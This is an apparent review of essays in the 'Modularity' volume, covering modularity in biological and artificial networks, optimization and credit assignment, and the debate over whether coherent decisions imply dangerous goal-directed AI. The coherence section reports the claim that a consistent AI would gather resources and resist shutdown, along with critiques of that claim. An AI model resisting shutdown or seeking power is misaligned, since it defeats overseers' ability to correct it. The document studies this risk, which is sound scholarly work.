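When a commenter raised connection costs, Wentworth replied that they could well matter in the human brain, but that he doubted they were the main cause of modularity across so many kinds of biological system. The 2013 experiment can't settle this, because it shows that connection costs can produce modularity but not how large those costs are in a cell such as *E. coli*, which has no wires between its genes.

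### Tests in neural networks

Recent work has mostly tested the effect of penalizing connections. Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, gave each of 131 artificial neurons a fixed position and penalized long, strong connections during training. As the penalty grew, modularity (Q) rose considerably and accuracy improved, until both peaked in about the same range of penalties and then fell. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity rose steadily during training in networks with a distance penalty but peaked early in networks without one. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that game-playing networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the penalty increased, but performance collapsed when it became too large.

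Networks can evolve a lower connection cost without becoming more modular. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes networks that evolved to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for accuracy alone lowered their connection cost, but their modularity stayed within a narrow range.

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks on five related calculations, with a penalty that pushes unneeded connections to zero. They scored how far the important connections in each layer served a single task. In the deepest layer, the median score was 0.883 with a strong penalty and 0.277 with none. A penalty that shrinks connections without removing them had much less effect. They could also extract the parts for separate tasks and rejoin them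 to perform a more complex calculation without further training. *Modularity* describes this kind of reuse.

The cost explanation is harder to apply to large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the most important neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, and two of different kinds shared 3.0 percent. Disrupting the neurons for one task reduced accuracy on others of the same kind by 25.9 percentage points, and on tasks of other kinds by 2.5 points.

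Nothing in the models' training penalized the number of active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of reasoning from interfering with one another, when a model reads a text and when it learns. This is close to Wentworth's view, since ordinary text requires the same few skills in changing combinations. But the study didn't compare models trained on varied text with models trained on uniform text, so it doesn't show that variety causes the separation. It also measured which neurons matter for which task, not how many connections run between the groups.

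*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that clearly separate modules in a neural network often did not specialize, and that only extreme separation reliably made them do so. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that each module has its own job.

During the Review, Wentworth predicted that trained neural networks, like organisms, would have modular structure that people can understand, because both reflect the structure of their environment. Results from language models fit his prediction about structure but don't establish his reason for it. As explanations for modularity in artificial networks, connection costs have far more direct experimental support than changing goals do. The question remains open in biology, and *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) begins with the question of why modular organisms evolve.

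### Models as investments and rare combinations of skills

Wentworth's other two essays are about how people should spend their effort. "Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments" compares solving problems with a gears-level model, which describes a system's inner parts and how they interact, to a black-box approach, which looks only at what goes in and what comes out. Gasarch (2022), in *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, illustrates the difference with marketing. A company using the black-box approach runs many advertising campaigns and keeps the ones that work. A gears-level company studies a lot of data, learns for instance that people who earn over $100,000 prefer brand-name chocolate, and plans its campaigns around that. The chocolate example is weak because a correlation shows what people buy but not why.

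A model, like a machine in a factory, is expensive at first and pays for itself through repeated use. Suppose that research into customers costs $60,000 and reduces the cost of finding a successful campaign from $10,000 to $4,000. The research saves $6,000 per campaign, so it pays for itself after 10 campaigns. A company that plans only three should experiment instead. The case for a model is stronger if the market is likely to change, since an understanding of why people buy may still apply when old test results don't.

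"Being the (Pareto) Best in the World" is about choosing skills. Becoming the world's best at one thing is extremely hard, but a person can be the best at a combination, in the sense that nobody else beats them at every skill in it. Imagine a million people with two unrelated skills, ranked from best to worst at the first. The person in place i qualifies if they are better at the second skill than everyone above them, which has a probability of 1/i. The expected number of people who qualify is

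1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 14.

With three unrelated skills, it is about 104. Someone who only wants to be very good has even better odds of standing out. If 1 percent of people are excellent at each skill, only 1 in 10,000 is excellent at two and 1 in a million at three.

Real skills are often correlated, which weakens the argument. If two skills follow a bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, about 13 people in 10,000 are in the top 1 percent at both, thirteen times as many as if the skills were independent. The advice therefore works best for skills that rarely go together, and it works only if some valuable problem needs both. Such problems plausibly exist because, as the editors note, specialists in separate fields can't easily share everything they know.

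### Which of the other essays are about interfaces?

Three of the other ten essays, "Selection vs Control", "The Credit Assignment Problem" and "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", are about the theory of agents. Four of the remaining seven are clearly about parts and what passes between them.

Rohin Shah summarizes Eric Drexler's proposal of Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals. In 2026 the leading developers build general-purpose models that often work in teams of agents. This division of labour resembles Drexler's picture, but the parts are much less specialized.

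Kaj Sotala explains Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. Some parts hold painful memories, and others try to keep those memories out of awareness. Sotala makes this less mysterious by imagining how one might design a robot to avoid repeating past disasters. The therapy tries to repair poor communication between the parts.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand's review of research on distributed teams deals with the same problem in organizations. Distance reduces trust and makes communication harder, though well-timed visits can make up for much of this. Van Nostrand concludes that teams with some members in an office and others elsewhere do worse than teams that are fully together or fully remote.

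In "You Have About Five Words", Raymond Arnold argues that a message loses detail as it spreads. A few colleagues can absorb a long explanation, but as a rule of thumb, someone who wants to coordinate thousands of people can count on only about five words getting through.

The other three are less closely related to the theme. Arnold's "The Schelling Choice is 'Rabbit', not 'Stag'" uses a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone joins, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Arnold advises people to assume that others will choose the rabbit unless the group has made a real agreement. Even if each of five people is 90 percent likely to join, the chance that all five will is only 59 percent (0.9⁵).

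Abram Demski's "Alignment Research Field Guide" gives practical advice to small groups that want to start AI alignment research. It treats members as researchers from the beginning and covers how to run meetings and exchange ideas. Wei Dai's "Forum participation as a research strategy" argues that writing posts and comments can contribute to research. Both essays are about how people share ideas, but they can be understood without the concept of modularity.

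Gasarch rated six of the fourteen essays excellent, including "Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments", two good and six "meh". He rated Wei Dai's essay only good, but admitted this might be unfair, since he had shared a blog since 2007 and the essay told him nothing new. His closing table misprints the number of "meh" essays in *Modularity* as 1, which reduces the total for the four books from 19 to 14.

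## Theories of the agent in the Modularity volume

Abram Demski wrote two of the three *Modularity* essays on the theory of agents, one about what optimization is and the other about how an agent learns from rewards. In the third, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent will look as if it has consistent preferences. Critics had already disputed that argument before the essay appeared in the book.

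### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) responds to "Risks from Learned Optimization", an essay in *Incentives* about AI systems that become optimizers during training. That essay counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. Demski thinks this definition covers only one kind of optimization, which he calls selection. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and keeps the best. A control process acts in the world and follows only one path, so every action matters.

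Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits. If only a fraction f of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it reaches, the process has done log₂(1/f) bits of optimization, so hitting the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes is 10 bits. An engineer who tests 1,024 random antenna designs and keeps the best can expect about 10 bits, and would need about 2,048 designs for 11. The measure suits selection because the candidates are known, each has a score, and a random candidate is an obvious baseline.

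Control has no such baseline. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within a one-degree band. That is 5 bits of control if the alternatives are 32 equally likely bands, but only 2 bits if the unheated room would have stayed within four of them. The room has only one history, so someone has to decide which alternatives to compare it with. An observer may also have to guess the goal, since a controller doesn't have to represent one.

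Evolution is Demski's example of powerful selection, because it tests many genomes by seeing which survive. He also counts gradient descent as selection, though its feedback is often imperfect. It trains a neural network by repeatedly making small changes that reduce its error. A thermostat is a controller, and would be one even with a perfect thermometer. A heat-seeking missile is also a controller. It may use a simple model to track its target, but Demski expects it to steer by fixed formulas rather than search through plans. A chess program is both a selector and a controller, because it searches through many possible moves but can't take a move back in the actual game.

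The multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts, is harder to classify. As in selection, every option stays available and no choice changes how good the others are. But Demski calls it control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. This suggests defining selection as optimization where only the final result matters. Evolution doesn't fit that definition, because it has no final result. Demski remains unsure, and suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

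The distinction matters for AI safety because a system could be a powerful controller without searching internally. Demski thinks such a system might be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal. Internal search can fail in a different way, because it finds what looks best in the system's model of the world, and that model may be wrong.

In his review of the essay, John Wentworth put the distinction on a list of ideas that should fit into a full theory of agents. He returned to it every few months without working out where it fits. Another reviewer preferred to treat systems that search internally as a special case of systems that reliably push the world towards some outcome. Wentworth objected that a system searching with a bad enough model may not optimize anything outside itself. His objection supports Demski's decision to keep the two ideas separate, even though Demski has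 no exact definition of either.

### Learning from rewards

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Demski defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy made of interacting parts. The parts could be employees, rules or the connections in a neural network.

The essay starts with an old dispute about classifier systems, which are programs made of many small rules. John Holland began working on them in the 1970s and wanted to credit each rule individually. In one early scheme, the "bucket brigade", a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules could accumulate money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing. Researchers who followed Holland's approach became known as the Michigan school. The rival Pittsburgh school scored whole sets of rules, so good and bad rules in a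 set were kept or discarded together. Demski compares the Michigan approach to a company that promotes and fires individuals, and the Pittsburgh approach to customers who choose between whole companies.

Two later methods made the dispute obsolete. Backpropagation calculates how a small change to each connection in a network would affect the overall error, which is what the bucket brigade was meant to do. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of actions, so a system can learn while it acts.

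Demski mainly argues that learning to act requires some kind of model connecting actions with results. A forecaster who gave rain a 30 percent chance and then sees rain knows which way to adjust. Someone who acts and gets a reward doesn't know which action produced it, or what reward another action would have produced. Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. Even methods called "model-free" tend to rely on a simulator that can replay the same task, or on dividing experience into episodes whose rewards don't affect one another.

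For example, suppose a delivery robot makes three choices and earns 10 points if its parcel arrives on time, and nothing otherwise. On one trip it takes the main road, makes a wrong turn, finds a shortcut and arrives on time. REINFORCE, a simple learning method, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that came after it. An actor-critic method also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The credit for an action is then

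reward received + critic's new estimate − critic's old estimate.

| Action | Critic's estimate before | Reward plus new estimate | Credit under REINFORCE | Credit under actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the main road | 5 | 6 | +10 | +1 |
| Makes a wrong turn | 6 | 4 | +10 | −2 |
| Finds a shortcut | 4 | 10 | +10 | +6 |

REINFORCE rewards the wrong turn as much as the shortcut, while the critic marks the wrong turn as a mistake. REINFORCE can still learn the correct turn because its errors cancel out over many trips, although this may take a long time. If the robot arrives on time after 80 percent of correct turns and 40 percent of wrong ones, correct turns receive an average credit of 8 and wrong turns 4. When the robot makes the correct turn with probability p, its average shift towards that turn is proportional to p(1 − p)(8 − 4), which is positive.

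A commenter raised REINFORCE as an objection, describing a version without episodes in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Demski first answered that this weighting was itself a model, though a bad one, because it treats rewards as coming mostly from recent actions. He then changed his mind, reasoning that the wrongly assigned credit should average out and that the weighting is better understood as how much the system values distant rewards. He granted that REINFORCE "now seems like a plausible counterexample".

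The revised essay discusses such methods but suggests that they still rely on assumptions. For the errors to cancel, the agent has to keep returning to the same situations, and in real life that could take longer than the universe will last. This is a good reason to expect agents with predictive models to learn faster, but it doesn't establish the original claim that learning to act is impossible without a predictive model.

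Demski cares about the gap because it seems to force agents into two layers, one that learns to predict and one that uses those predictions to learn how to act. The predictive layer needs protection from the agent's goals, because a system that adjusted its beliefs to suit them could develop parasites like those in the bucket brigade. But an agent also has practical reasons to influence its beliefs, for instance by directing its limited computing power to important questions. Evolution doesn't need the two layers because reproductive success directly determines which genomes spread. An animal can't learn this way within its lifetime, because the method works by eliminating unsuccessful individuals.

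Gasarch rated the essay "meh", saying it had some good ideas but "goes off topic and is too long". Demski had partly anticipated this criticism during the Review, when he wrote that he had rushed the introduction to reach the gradient gap and would want to rewrite much of the essay for a book.

### The case for consistent preferences

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and a colleague later copied it to LessWrong with his approval. It asks why anyone should expect a good decision-maker to maximize expected utility, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The argument, with the conclusion about danger that writers on AI risk often add, runs as follows:

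1. If no set of consistent values and probabilities fits an agent's choices, the agent will follow dominated strategies. That is, it will do worse than it could have in some respect it cares about, and no better in any other.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, or at least none that humans can spot.
3. To humans, it will therefore look like an agent that maximizes expected utility.
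4. Such an agent will pursue goals in dangerous ways, for instance by gathering resources and resisting attempts to shut it down.

Yudkowsky supports the first step with examples. In one, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are holding a slice of mushroom and pay one cent to swap it for pineapple. They then swap for onion and back to mushroom, both for free, and end up where they started with one cent less. After a thousand rounds they have lost $10, which is why philosophers call the trick a money pump.

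The same can happen with quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. No consistent exchange rate would explain all her trades if she wants more fruit. The argument needs that assumption about what she wants because, as a commenter pointed out, the trades make sense if she dislikes fruit. If each apple is worth −2 to her and each orange −7, her total rises with every trade, from −23 to −21, −18 and −17.

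Probabilities have to be consistent too. Someone who gives heads a 60 percent chance and tails 70 percent would value a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They would swap an apple for that promise and lose a fifth of an apple however the coin landed.

The most elaborate example is a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that

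u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million).

The second means that 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), and doubling both sides gives the opposite of the first inequality.

To exploit these preferences, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that is set to the $1 million prize. A coin flip decides whether the person gets to play at all. Before the flip, they pay a cent to change the switch to the 90 percent chance of $5 million, because they prefer a 45 percent overall chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If the coin lets them play, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to change it back.

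Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that these examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs. He cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real result, but says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration.

### Whether consistency implies goals

Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior", printed in the 2018 set, disputes the final step, from maximizing expected utility to dangerous goals. Any behavior maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world. A robot that only twitches on the floor is a perfect maximizer if its utility function gives 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. The pizza buyer could likewise value going round in circles. So knowing that an AI maximizes expected utility isn't enough to tell whether it will seek power. In "Coherent behaviour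 in the real world is an incoherent concept" (2019), Richard Ngo found Shah broadly correct, though Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions behind that analysis.

Wentworth replied to Shah in a review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that the theorems assume the agent has resources, such as money or energy, that it would rather not waste. Many systems clearly don't maximize expected utility with respect to those resources, so the theorems do have content. For example, a bacterium has to use its limited energy efficiently, so the theorems should make testable predictions about how it searches for food. Shah agreed that the theorems are informative once someone specifies the resources. He was objecting to the abstract argument that an AI must be dangerous merely because it is intelligent. By the end, Wentworth thought he and Shah were "basically aligned".

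Wentworth also had doubts, because an idealized financial market wastes nothing, yet in general it doesn't behave like a single agent maximizing expected utility. It contains many traders, and its internal state matters. He thought no one had yet found the right theorem, and that it might describe a market of agents that each maximize expected utility.

Ngo wrote in a review that including the essay was "quite misleading" because so much criticism of its implications for AI had gone unanswered. Wentworth had argued that agents with a large effect on the world will generally want resources. Ngo found that reasonable but thought it a different kind of argument from Yudkowsky's, closer to economics. In Ngo's view, it couldn't support specific claims about how an advanced AI would think, such as Yudkowsky's claim that deferring to humans is unnatural for such an AI. One user answered that an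 influential essay deserves a place even if it is wrong, as John Searle's Chinese Room argument does in a collection on the philosophy of mind. Ngo replied that a review of 2019 should reflect current thinking.

Shah opposed putting the essay in an alignment volume without a substantial rewrite. He would have supported including it elsewhere, because such arguments had improved his own decisions. Wentworth also wanted it outside alignment, so that biologists and others might find a use for it. The editors put it in *Modularity*.

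Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the risk depends on what is likely. An outside observer may be able to explain any behavior as consistent, but the agent can still be in conflict with itself. Grace imagines an assistant that agrees to a $5-a-week gym membership, upgrades to a $7 one with morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. If it just likes gyms and money, it now pays $6 a week for something worse than the $5 membership. Both the agent and its makers then have a reason to change how it behaves.

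Grace expects an inconsistent agent to become more goal-directed as it becomes consistent. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that someone could deliberately build a consistent agent without ordinary goals. Her reply therefore restores some of the concern that AI will tend to become goal-directed.

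### Whether the theorems exist

A more basic objection is that none of the theorems writers cite proves that inconsistent agents follow dominated strategies, as Elliott Thornley found in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not concern dominated strategies. Betting arguments like the one about the coin restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

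Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's counterexample, someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single utility scale can represent their preferences.

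An agent with such a gap can protect itself from a money pump by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose the dollar. With the rule, it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and a dollar it gave up. Thornley shows that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences contain no cycles like the pizza buyer's, and that it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

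Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two options won't object to a swap in either direction, so a trader can always choose the direction that completes the money pump. This doesn't answer Thornley, whose rule gives the agent a reason to refuse the last swap. Other critics argued that an agent following the rule will, after enough decisions, act as if its preferences were complete. This reply is stronger, but it concerns how the agent ends up behaving and doesn't supply the missing theorem. The LessWrong user Said Achmiz had questioned completeness when the essay first appeared on the site, and the moderator who promoted it agreed that something was missing.

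About a year after Thornley's essay, Wentworth wrote that its arguments were "not quite right in a few ways" but close to an important truth. The classic theorems start from a list of properties that a powerful agent may not have. He sketched a new theorem about agents that steer distant parts of the world, and said he knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately consistent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore fails as a proof about advanced AI, but his examples still show how particular inconsistencies can leave an agent, including a person, worse off.

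### Preferences of language models

Researchers have since begun to measure how consistent AI systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a scale of utilities to the answers. The scale fitted larger models better. Cycles like the pizza buyer's were also rarer in larger models, with a probability below 1 percent in the largest, and larger models' ratings of gambles were closer to the expected utility of the possible outcomes. This is some evidence for the tendency Grace describes, though the study measured the models' answers to questions, and they may act differently when they carry out tasks.

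Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that surveys of language models' cultural values gave unstable results when the format of the questions changed, which is a reason for caution. Thornley's distinction between preferential gaps and indifference raises a further problem for experiments that make a model pick one of two options. The model has to pick something in either case, so a single answer can't show which it has. Researchers would need to improve one option slightly, as with the dollar and the egg, and see whether the model's choices change.
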